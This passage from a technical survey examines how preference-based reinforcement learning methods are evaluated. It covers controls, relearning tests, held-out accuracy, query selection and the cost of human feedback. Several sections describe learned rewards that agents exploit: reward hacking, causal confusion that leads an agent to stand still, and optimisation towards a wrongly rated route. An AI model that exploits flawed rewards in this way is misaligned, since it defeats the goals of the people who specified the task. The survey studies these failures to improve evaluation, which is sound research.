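| Push past wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The answers clearly helped on coffee push and sweep. On push, OPRIDE scored only 1.6 points more than the agent with no reward, well within the variation between runs. On soccer, it barely beat the agent trained on the negative of the true reward.

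The older methods did even worse against the controls, scoring below the zero reward in 21 of 28 comparisons. These comparisons are not exact, because OPRIDE also changes the discount factor during training and the controls may do the same. Still, someone who saw only the older methods' scores might have credited their learned rewards with results that the data alone could have exceeded.

The rescaled return from the previous section would be more informative here if the zero-reward agent replaced the random one. If an agent trained on the true reward scored 100 on push, the result would be (59.1 − 57.5) / (100 − 57.5), or about 0.04. Dividing the score by 100 in the usual way would give 0.59.

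How well the control performs depends partly on the composition of the data. Yang, Hu and colleagues note that slightly perturbed scripted behaviour made up all of Li and colleagues' data but only 5% of their own. They believe this is why wrong rewards did less well in their tests.

Offline papers from 2026 vary in how they handle the problem. *OPRIDE* reports the controls for Meta-World, but on navigation and locomotion tasks from the D4RL collection it compares only preference-based methods. Yang, Hsu and colleagues instead rely mainly on recordings of agents that explored without a task. They also test their method with the weight of the preference loss set to zero, which serves much the same purpose as a constant reward. The full method did better on both tasks they tested this way, which were walking with the walker and walking with a four-legged robot.

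### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

When the agent collects its own experience, the reward function changes throughout training. The agent may learn to stand from an early version and to run from a later one. The final score therefore reflects all of these versions, and an agent trained only on the last one might not learn the task.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from random initial weights, and scored that agent on the true reward. They call the original agent the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*.

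The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A simulated teacher, whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, gave 2,000 answers about 50-step segments. The researchers kept the number of answers fixed and varied how much the sampler trained between feedback sessions, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each.

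More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. An evaluator using only the usual score would have preferred the settings that produced the least reusable rewards.

McKinney and colleagues suspect the queries are responsible. A well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so nearly all the segments in the 8-million-step dataset they examined had a high true reward. Few showed the transition from poor to good behaviour. A relearner begins with poor behaviour, on which the reward network has had little training data.

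However, a relearner may score low even with a good reward, because the training algorithm was unstable or had poor settings. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, object that judging a reward by the policy trained on it confuses the quality of the reward with the success of the training.

Comparing the two agents' learned returns would help separate these explanations. Suppose the sampler has a true return of 900 and a learned return of 50, and the relearner has a true return of 200. If the relearner's learned return is 70, the finished reward scores the worse behaviour higher, so it is wrong. If the relearner's learned return is 20, the reward still ranks the two agents correctly, but the relearner failed to find the better behaviour. The published HalfCheetah curves show only true returns, so they are consistent with both explanations.

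In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so a failure of training could not explain a bad result. The environment was a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the true reward favoured staying in the inner half. With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing.

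The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the network had little data about the outer half and sometimes gave cells there very high rewards by accident. Averaging five networks solved the problem in this environment, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers scored about the same with one network as with five, so the difference did not show in their scores.

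Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes. Suppose every network gives the inner cells a reward of 1, and its values for unvisited cells are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A single network then wrongly gives about 16% of the unvisited cells a higher reward than the inner cells. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the share of such cells to about 1%.

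In a third environment, a 10 × 10 grid with a goal in one corner, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the relearners, but the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps. The learned reward got worse as measured by EPIC distance, but not noticeably worse as measured by the relearning test.

These environments are simple, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a linear function of the network's inputs. McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help in larger tasks. Relearning failures also occur in larger tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already found them in Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), although the paper covers the test in only about half a page.

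A successful relearner is stronger evidence of a good reward than a successful sampler, because it learned only from the finished reward. But its success doesn't show that the reward ranks all policies correctly, since a reward that misranks only the inferior policies could also pass the test. The result also applies only to the environment and kind of agent tested.

### Accuracy on held-out answers

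An evaluator can also set aside some of the teacher's answers and check whether the learned reward predicts them. Let M be the number of held-out queries without ties, and let $\sigma_i^+$ and $\sigma_i^-$ be the segments that the teacher preferred and rejected in query i. The *held-out accuracy* is

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat R(\sigma_i^+) > \hat R(\sigma_i^-)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If the reward gives the preferred segment a higher partial return in 90 of 100 queries, its accuracy is 90%. This measure needs only the answers, so evaluators can use it with human teachers as well.

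A good reward can have less than 100% accuracy. If the teacher answers a random 10% of queries wrongly, even the true reward will be about 90% accurate. Potential shaping can also lower accuracy without changing the optimal policies, because it can change how the reward ranks segments.

A highly accurate learned reward does not guarantee a good agent either. Suppose a delivery robot can choose one of three routes, with true rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Route A makes up 60% of the training data, B 39% and C 1%. The learned reward is exactly right for A and B but gives C a value of 1.1, so an agent that maximizes it will choose C, the worst route.

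If the evaluator draws pairs from the same data and leaves out pairs of identical routes, the learned reward ranks about 96% of them correctly. Its average error is 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011. But the robot takes route C every time, which is the worst possible policy.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently small error on the training distribution guarantees low regret, provided the data cover every transition. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. The paper also shows that similar problems can remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy.

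The route example shows why both statements can be true. C can look better than A only if the errors on these two routes add up to at least 1. Each error has a weight of at least 0.01 in the average, so an average error below 0.01 rules this mistake out. If C made up only a millionth of the data, the average error would have to be below a millionth to rule it out.

The regret bound for EPIC depends on coverage in the same way. A policy that always takes route C makes this route 100 times as common as it was in the data, so the factor K in that bound is at least 100. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's result about nearly aligned weights also shows that a small error can accompany an unlimited loss.

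Because the error may be confined to a few transitions, it can also take little feedback to fix. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a human-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. Its queries compare the behaviour of an agent trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy. In the example, such a query would compare route C with a route from the reference policy, and a single answer could expose the mistake. Random pairs would include C only about 2% of the time.

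### Causal confusion

The mistake about route C happened by chance because the data were sparse. A learned reward can also be systematically wrong if it relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Researchers call this *causal confusion*.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room without spilling, and in 95% of the comparisons, the robot moves more slowly in the better clip. A reward that depends only on slowness is then 95% accurate on both the training data and held-out answers. An agent that maximises this reward stands still and never delivers the cup.

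In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found on several simulated robot tasks that learned rewards could make very few errors on test preferences but still produce poor policies. The problem became worse when they gave the reward network irrelevant features, added errors to the teacher's answers, or hid part of the state from it.

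They found that optimising such a reward drives the agent away from the behaviour in the training data. Its learned return rises while its true return stays low. Adding more answers about the same recordings may not help, because the misleading feature still predicts the right choice in most of them. In the cup example, the teacher needs to see clips in which slowness and success don't occur together, such as one of a robot that doesn't move at all.

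Reward models for language models have a related weakness. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues in which a reward model predicted human choices less reliably as its scores for the responses increased. Optimisation pushes a language model towards high-scoring responses, so average accuracy over all responses overstates how reliable the reward model is for this purpose.

### Queries that do not help the current agent

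The learned reward may also become more accurate about behaviour that makes no difference to the agent. Many methods choose queries on which several reward networks disagree, because answers to those queries should improve the reward most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these queries often concern behaviour the current agent no longer produces. If a robot can walk but not yet run, asking someone to compare two ways of falling makes the reward more accurate but doesn't help the robot to run.

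In their first test, a point had to move across a square to a goal. The true reward at each step was minus the distance to the goal, and the teacher answered only eight queries about segments of five steps. Queries chosen at random or by disagreement mostly used segments outside the region the current policy visited. Choosing segments from recent behaviour produced a better agent. The reward it learned differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strongly.

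Hu and colleagues checked for the problem in larger tasks by computing how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. For PEBBLE, this likelihood was low on walker and cheetah tasks. When they drew the queries from recent behaviour and changed nothing else, both the likelihood and the agent's true return rose substantially.

The full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE. It draws queries only from the latest trajectories, usually the last 10 instead of the last 100. It takes half of the experience used to update the agent from this same recent set. It also cuts each pair of queried segments into 20 pairs of shorter segments that keep the original label, which gives the reward network more examples.

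The table shows true returns for the first six tasks and success rates in percent for the last three. SURF, another extension of PEBBLE, uses the reward network's confident predictions as additional labels.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
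| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row, but each method had only five runs and the results vary a lot. On the walking task, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is more than four times the approximate standard error. On the door-unlocking task, the lead is 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 24, so it could easily be due to chance.

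The comparison with PEBBLE also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the queries, because QPA changes two other things. The experiment that changed only the queries is better evidence of their effect. In a further test, Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store of past behaviour, and performance fell.

*OPRIDE* provides similar evidence for offline learning, where there is no recent behaviour to choose from. It trains several reward functions and computes a value function from each. It then picks the two trajectories that maximise

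$$\big| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \big|$$

Suppose one value function gives trajectories 1 and 2 values of 10 and 5, and another gives them 2 and 6. The expression is |8 − (−1)| = 9. The first function rates trajectory 1 higher and the second rates trajectory 2 higher, so the teacher's answer will be evidence against one of them. If both functions gave the same difference between the trajectories, the expression would be zero and the answer could not distinguish them.

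Yang, Hu and colleagues compared choosing queries by value with two other rules on seven Meta-World tasks, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The average scores were 83 for queries chosen by value, 58 for random queries, and 57 for queries on which the reward functions disagreed. As in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, choosing the queries where the reward was most uncertain was no better than choosing at random. These tests used ten answers per task, and the advantage of choosing by value might shrink with more.

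Focusing queries on the agent's own behaviour may make the learned reward less reusable. In the HalfCheetah experiment, when the answers mostly covered good behaviour, the samplers performed best and the relearners performed worst. QPA might avoid this problem because it asks about poor behaviour early in training and better behaviour as the agent improves. A relearning test could check this, since the scores of agents trained alongside the reward don't show whether it is reusable.

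### Evidence from language models

Developers of language models use *reward models* that score whole responses to a prompt. They rely heavily on held-out accuracy to compare these reward models because training a language model on each one would be expensive. Several studies have tested whether the more accurate reward model also produces the better language model.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues used a synthetic setting with a known true reward. They found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies, and the strength of the correlation depended on how the researchers built the test set.

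In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be extremely slow if it gives similar scores to the responses the language model usually produces. A less accurate reward model that separates those responses more clearly can lead to better results in the same training time.

Suppose a language model gives response A half the time, B almost half the time, and C one time in a thousand. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0 and 1. One reward model gives them 0.01, 0 and 1, which is the right order. Another gives them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts A above C. The language model improves slowly with the first reward model, because A and B get nearly the same reward and C is rare. Training with the second quickly shifts it from B to A, which raises the average true reward from about 0.45 to 0.9. With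 enough training, the first reward model would still lead to the better result.

A reward model can suit one language model but not another, because different language models produce different responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, gives some support to this. Its scores predicted performance well when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished responses. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, which also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same base model.

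The same applies to agents that act over many steps. A learned reward has to be correct about the behaviour the agent will reach, and it has to distinguish clearly between the kinds of behaviour the agent shows now. Held-out accuracy measures only whether the reward ranks behaviours correctly on a particular set of queries.

### When the agent's score is enough

The best argument for judging a method by its agent's score is that users get the agent's behaviour, not the reward function. On this view, the learned reward only has to be right in the situations the agent encounters. If a robot always carries a cup safely, errors in how the reward rates throwing the cup don't affect the user.

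Hu and colleagues give a bound that makes the idea more precise. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the steps that the policy takes in the long run. The agent also estimates how much learned reward will follow each action, and α is the average error of those estimates. The estimates then differ from the true expected return by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

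on average over the same steps. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.5, the limit is 1.5. When returns can reach 100, the agent is judging its current behaviour quite accurately, however wrong the reward may be elsewhere.

But the bound applies only to the current policy. In the earlier example, a robot that always takes route A has an ε of zero, even though the learned reward overrates route C. If the robot ever tries C, training will switch it to C, the worst route. A learned reward that is accurate where the agent currently goes is therefore enough only if further training doesn't take the agent somewhere else.

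Regular feedback provides some protection, because once the robot starts taking route C, clips of that route appear in the queries and the teacher can correct the reward. This protection ends with the last query, but training often continues long afterwards. An evaluator should therefore keep training the agent for some time after the last answer and report the later score too. Offline learning lacks this protection because the agent never produces new behaviour for the teacher to correct.

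The defence works when the developer keeps the trained agent, stops training it and discards the reward, and when the test episodes resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. A high true return is then direct evidence of how well the agent will perform for users. A constant-reward control is still necessary to show that the teacher's answers were responsible for that return, but a user who only wants a working robot may not care whether they were.

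A developer who wants to reuse the reward needs more evidence. The next agent may have a different network, a stronger algorithm or a changed environment, and it may visit states that the first agent avoided. McKinney and colleagues accept that relearning failures may not matter to someone who needs only a passable policy in the original environment. But they argue that a method with these failures has used the reward network as a training aid for learning a policy from preferences, and has not learned a reward function in any proper sense.

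## Counting human feedback as a cost

An agent's score is hard to judge without knowing how much human feedback it took. *Feedback efficiency* means the performance a method reaches with a given amount of feedback, or the amount of feedback it needs to reach a given performance. If two methods both reach a normalised return of 0.8, but one used 100 answers and the other 10,000, the first is more efficient because it needed far less human work. Papers usually measure feedback by the number of queries, although some queries take a person much longer to answer than others or reveal much more about the reward.

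### Units of feedback

Suppose a person compares 1,000 pairs of 50-step segments. The same work looks like this in other units:

| Unit | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Segments watched | 2,000 | No segment appears twice |
| Time steps watched | 100,000 | 50 steps per segment |
| Working time | 67 minutes | 4 seconds per query |
| Wages | $8 | $7.25 per hour |
| Information | At most 1,000 bits | No ties |

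Some papers also report the amount of feedback as a share of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, report that their teachers gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. This share falls if the agent trains for longer on the same feedback, even though the person does no less work. For example, the 100,000 steps in the table are 10% of a run of one million steps but 1% of a run of ten million.

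A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less information. If the reward network gives one segment a 73% chance of being preferred, the answer carries at most 0.84 bits. At 95%, it carries at most 0.29 bits.

A person can also rate segments one at a time instead of comparing them. Kharyal and colleagues gave their rating method, R4, and the preference-based methods the same budget, counting each rating or comparison as one. They point out that a person would then have to watch twice as many trajectories for the preference-based methods, or 2,000 instead of 1,000 with a budget of 1,000.

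The advantage reverses when feedback is counted in bits. A rating on a scale with n classes carries up to log₂ n bits. The eight people in the R4 user study each chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12, so a rating could carry up to 2 bits on the shortest scale and 3.6 on the longest. In practice the ratings carried less, because people used the classes unevenly, and some put only one trajectory in a class. If someone with four classes puts 85% of the trajectories in one and 5% in each of the others, a rating carries 0.85 bits on average.

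A ranking contains less information than its number of pairwise comparisons suggests. A person who ranks four segments from best to worst implicitly compares six pairs, but some of those results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. There are only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, so the answer carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. A program that treats the ranking as six independent answers therefore overstates the evidence. Ranking can still save viewing time, since the person watches four segments instead of the twelve in six separate queries.

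More information per answer does not always produce a better agent. Christiano and colleagues tested a simulated teacher that gave the exact total reward of each segment, which is far more informative than a choice between two segments. Learning from choices still worked much better on the robot tasks. They suggest that reward sizes varied so much that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

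### Time and price per query

Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computer cost about $700 a month and each run took about a day, so the computer cost per run was about $25.

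"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that further reductions in feedback were already bringing diminishing returns, because the costs of computing and labour were comparable. Suppose a new method halves the number of answers but doubles the training time. Labour falls from $36 to $18 and computing rises from $25 to $50, so the total rises from $61 to $68. These figures use 2017 prices and assume that anyone can answer the queries. If the queries need a specialist who charges $200 an hour, the five hours of labour cost $1,000, and halving them saves $500, far more than the extra $25 of computing.

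The number of queries can also grow much faster than the time people spend answering them. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long on average. Counting only queries would make their method look about a hundred times less efficient.

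Clip length involves a similar trade-off. They found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Suppose a 50-step query takes 4 seconds to answer, and a 100-step query takes 8 seconds but improves the reward 1.5 times as much. The longer clip is better if the budget is 1,000 queries, but the shorter one is better if the budget is one hour, because the person can answer either 900 short queries or 450 long ones, which are worth only 675 short ones.

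However, very short clips can be hard to judge. In the video game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the clips were too confusing.

For PEBBLE's robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, Lee and colleagues shortened the segments from 50 steps to 10 and used budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 queries. A simulated teacher answered all of these queries. At four seconds each, a person would need between 2.8 and 56 hours, although very short segments might take less time. When the researchers answered queries themselves, they needed only 50 to 200 per behaviour and at most an hour.

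Giving feedback takes effort as well as time. Participants in the R4 study reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 after giving up to 100 ratings per task, which suggests that rating was not very demanding. But nobody in the study compared pairs, so the figure doesn't show whether rating takes less effort than comparing.

### Summarising a budget curve

To measure feedback efficiency, an evaluator can train agents with several budgets and plot their scores against the number of queries. Let S(n) be the average score with a budget of n. Three common ways to summarise the curve are the score at a fixed budget N, the number of queries needed to reach a threshold c, and the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average score:

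$$S(N) \qquad\qquad \min\{n : S(n) \ge c\} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{N_2 - N_1}\int_{N_1}^{N_2} S(n)\, dn$$

Two methods can rank differently under these summaries. Suppose method A scores 0.60 with 100 queries and 0.90 with 1,000, while method B scores 0.75 and 0.80. If both scores rise linearly between these points, they are equal at 640 queries.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
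| Score at 100 queries | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| Score at 1,000 queries | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Queries to reach 0.75 | 550 | 100 or fewer | B |
| Queries to reach 0.85 | 850 | More than 1,000 | A |
| Average score, 100 to 1,000 queries | 0.75 | 0.775 | B |

B reaches 0.75 with less than a fifth of the answers A needs, but A reaches 0.80 with 700 answers while B needs 1,000.

The average score depends on the range of query budgets. If both methods stay at their final scores until 2,000 queries, the averages become 0.83 for A and 0.79 for B, putting A ahead. A logarithmic axis also changes the average because it gives small budgets more weight. Over the original range, it would widen B's lead from 0.025 to about 0.07. Evaluators should therefore choose the range and scale before seeing the results, based on the budgets users are likely to have.

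Each point on a budget curve requires its own training runs. Testing four budgets with ten runs each means training 40 agents. Most papers instead mainly show *learning curves*, which plot the score against environment steps at a fixed query budget.

A learning curve can't replace a budget curve, because the budget affects when an agent receives its answers. The PEBBLE walker with a budget of 1,400 received 140 answers per session, so it reached 400 answers during its third session. The walker with a budget of 400 received 40 per session, so its answers were spread over ten sessions and also covered the better behaviour it learned later.

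### Two early efficiency claims

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses a newer learning algorithm, PPO. On the walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 answers and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched its reference agent, but Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

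The unequal budgets favour the older method, so they make PEBBLE's lead more convincing. But the comparison doesn't measure how many times more efficient PEBBLE is. If Preference PPO still falls short with 2,100 answers, it needs more than 1.5 times as many as PEBBLE, and the factor could be 2 or 20. Measuring the factor would require raising the budget until Preference PPO reached its target.

Much of PEBBLE's advantage came from making better use of experience that needed no human answers. On the four-legged robot, updating the rewards of old experience improved performance substantially with the same 1,400 answers, and the initial exploration phase improved it further. Adding this phase to Preference PPO also helped on two of the three tasks. PEBBLE's method of choosing queries helped less consistently. Asking about pairs with uncertain predictions beat choosing pairs at random on the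 four-legged robot, but not on the walker or the cheetah.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) presents REED, which also learns from experience without labels. REED trains part of the reward network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network can learn this from everything the agent has done, so it already represents how the environment works when it starts to learn from the teacher's answers.

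According to the REED paper, REED with 50 answers performs as well as existing methods with 500. The table shows the normalised returns, averaged over training, for PEBBLE, the two versions of REED, and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), another extension of PEBBLE.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 answers | REED (distillation), 50 | REED (contrastive), 50 | MRN, 50 | PEBBLE, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
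| Quadruped, walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

With 50 answers, REED clearly improves on PEBBLE for the walker and the cheetah. The claim of a tenfold saving in answers is less well supported. The better version of REED scores higher than PEBBLE with ten times the answers only on the four-legged robot, where MRN with 500 answers scored 1.10. For the cheetah, REED scores 0.16 lower than PEBBLE with 500 answers, with a standard error of about 0.10. The two could be equally good, but REED could also be worse by 0.3, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't establish that they perform equally.

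The result also depends on using the right version of REED for each task. The contrastive version did worse than plain PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, and the distillation version failed completely on two robot-arm tasks. A user limited to 50 answers would not know in advance which to choose. Metcalf and colleagues report in their abstract that REED scored 83% on the four-legged robot, but their table lists this score for MRN and 65% for the better version of REED.

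The saving was smaller for robot arms. On a button-pressing task, the contrastive version scored 0.49 with 2,500 answers, compared with 0.66 for PEBBLE with 10,000.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of segments that should be easy to compare, rather than the most uncertain pairs. It keeps segments in which the robot's hand moves a lot, then picks pairs with different main directions of movement. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting hand positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its own experience.

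The SENIOR paper adds its method to both PEBBLE and MRN and tests it on six Meta-World tasks. The table gives success rates in percent after a million steps, averaged over five runs. For each task, the column for the best older method shows the highest success rate among five older methods, including PEBBLE and MRN.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | Best older method | SENIOR with PEBBLE | SENIOR with MRN |
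|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock door | 250 | 82 | 90 | 92 | 98 |
| Close window | 250 | 60 | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| Press handle | 250 | 42 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Open window | 250 | 20 | 78 | 68 | 90 |
| Open door | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Unlock door | 1,000 | 52 | 66 | 84 | 96 |

At the same budget, SENIOR succeeded in an average of 86% of episodes with PEBBLE and 97% with MRN, while the older methods averaged between 53% and 70%. This large improvement is the strongest part of the evidence.

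Ni and colleagues also claim that SENIOR is at least four times as feedback-efficient as other methods. They trained agents on two tasks with 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 answers. On the door-locking task, SENIOR with MRN came close to 100% success with 250 answers, and they say other methods needed 1,000 or more.

This factor depends heavily on the threshold. If 90% is good enough, the best older method also needed only 250 answers, so SENIOR saves no answers by this measure. The factor is also uncertain because the tested budgets are far apart. If one method fails with 150 answers and succeeds with 250, and another fails with 500 and succeeds with 1,000, the true ratio could be between 2 and 6.7.

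The answers came from a scripted teacher, for which every pair is equally easy. The experiment therefore can't show whether choosing clearer pairs saves people time or reduces their mistakes, which was part of the reason for choosing them.

In *UBP2*, Nabail and colleagues have the agent plan with learned models only while queries remain. On ten Meta-World tasks, its success rate averaged 76.1% over the million training steps, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for MRN, which are both model-free. A version of UBP2 that ignored uncertainty when planning and choosing queries averaged 62.6%, so a learned model of the environment helped little by itself.

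Some tasks remained difficult. UBP2 averaged 29.9% on hammering and 36.4% on sweeping an object into a hole, although both were the best results among the four methods. Its overall average fell from 76.1% to 69.3% when Nabail and colleagues changed only how it chose queries, so that it no longer favored pairs with high predicted and uncertain rewards.

Like the normalised returns that Metcalf and colleagues average over training, these figures depend heavily on how many environment steps the agent needs to learn. They don't measure how well it would do with fewer answers. Nabail and colleagues tested smaller feedback budgets separately on two tasks and report that UBP2 remained effective.

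The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* saves answers by learning only a correction g to a reward that someone has already written:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction should be zero wherever the written reward is right, so the training loss penalises corrections to pairs that the written reward ranks correctly. In pairs that it ranks wrongly, the loss penalises corrections to the trajectory the teacher prefers. Suppose the written reward gives trajectory A a return of 10 and B a return of 6, but the teacher prefers B. The program could fix the ranking by raising B or lowering A, and the penalty pushes the program towards lowering A. This is often the right correction, because written rewards usually go wrong by overrating bad behaviour. Both penalties fade over time because it is not always right.

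The method outperformed learning from scratch, and needed substantially fewer preferences, on a set of tasks in which agents exploit flaws in a written reward. But the written reward already contains information that someone has to provide. If an engineer takes two hours to write it, that is as much time as 1,800 answers at four seconds each. The method also needs a reference policy, and its queries use whole trajectories, which take longer to watch than short segments. The paper's comparisons with other ways of correcting the same written reward are fairer, because those methods start with the same advantage.

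### What the count leaves out

People sometimes can't answer a query. Christiano and colleagues discard these queries, but the person has still watched both clips. If people skip 10% of queries, collecting 1,000 usable answers takes about 1,111 queries. A paper should state whether it reports the number of queries or the number of usable answers. Metcalf and colleagues include a simulated teacher that skips 10% of queries after the program has chosen them, so a nominal budget of 500 queries gives about 450 labels.

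Rating two clips as equal takes as long as choosing between them and still provides some information. Christiano and colleagues found these ties useful if they were not too common. But when many Atari clips show no points being scored, raters can spend much of their time marking ties between uneventful clips.

Pairs that are too alike to judge are more misleading. If two clips look identical and a person guesses, the answer is completely unpredictable, so it appears to carry a full bit of information, but it reveals nothing about the reward. PEBBLE usually picks the pairs whose outcomes are hardest for its reward network to predict. An error-free simulated teacher can answer even the closest of these correctly, so every answer provides some information. A person may be guessing, and may also take longer to decide.

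Building a dataset with equal numbers of trajectories in each rating class can take more human ratings than the dataset contains. In the offline tests of R4, Kharyal and colleagues sorted trajectories by true return and took an equal number from each class. Without the true return, a person would have to rate trajectories until every class was full. If only 10% of trajectories are good and the dataset needs 20 good ones, the person would have to rate about 200.

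Nabail and colleagues name several methods that start with other data. One first learns a reward model on similar tasks, and another uses human demonstrations and a pretrained model of the environment. Such preparation can be worthwhile if many new tasks share it. If a developer collects 1,000 answers on each of ten earlier tasks, and each new task then needs only 50, one new task takes 10,050 answers in total. With 100 new tasks, the average falls to 150 answers per task. Readers could not see this difference if only the 50 were reported.

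Environment steps are easy to collect in a simulator but much harder to collect on a real robot. The SENIOR agents trained for a million steps. At 20 steps per second, this would take a real robot almost 14 hours, not counting resets or repairs, while a person could answer the 250 queries in 17 minutes. A method that halves the queries but doubles the steps would be a poor choice for such a robot. Training in simulation can reduce the need for real steps. Ni and colleagues trained policies in a simulator adjusted to match the real setup, then ran them on a robot arm without further training. SENIOR opened a real door in 85% of attempts, compared with 100% in simulation.

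Tuning can multiply the number of answers needed. Ni and colleagues tried three rates at which SENIOR's exploration bonus fades and reported the best results. With five runs for each rate and 250 answers per run, this takes 3,750 answers per task. At four seconds each, a person would need more than four hours to give them, compared with 17 minutes for a single run. For the tests on the real robot arm, they also chose each method's best policy from all its runs, so the total feedback includes the answers used in the rejected runs.

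Nabail and colleagues tune UBP2's planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, separately for each environment. They report that increasing it from 7 to 11 steps improved performance on three tasks, but that looking further ahead took much more computation. If a user has to find the best horizon with human feedback, each value tried requires new answers, except where earlier ones can be reused.

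A user without a true reward to tune on would also have to ask people to judge the finished agents. These judgments are feedback too, even if the reward network never trains on them.

A more complete estimate of the cost is

$$C = \frac{w\,(Q\,t + H)}{3600} + C_{\text{computing}} + C_{\text{robot}}$$

Here Q is the number of queries shown, including skipped ones and those used for tuning, t is the average time per query in seconds, and w is the hourly wage. H is the time in seconds that people spend on other work, such as writing instructions, giving demonstrations or checking the results. Suppose a method uses 250 queries per run, is run 15 times, and needs an hour of preparation. At four seconds per query and $20 an hour, the human work costs $103. The 250 queries of the final run account for less than $6 of this.

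### When a model answers the queries

A vision-language model could answer the queries in place of a person, given images and a written description of the goal. The number of queries would then measure calls to the model, not human effort. A method that uses 20,000 answers from a model could need much less human time than one that uses 500 answers from people.

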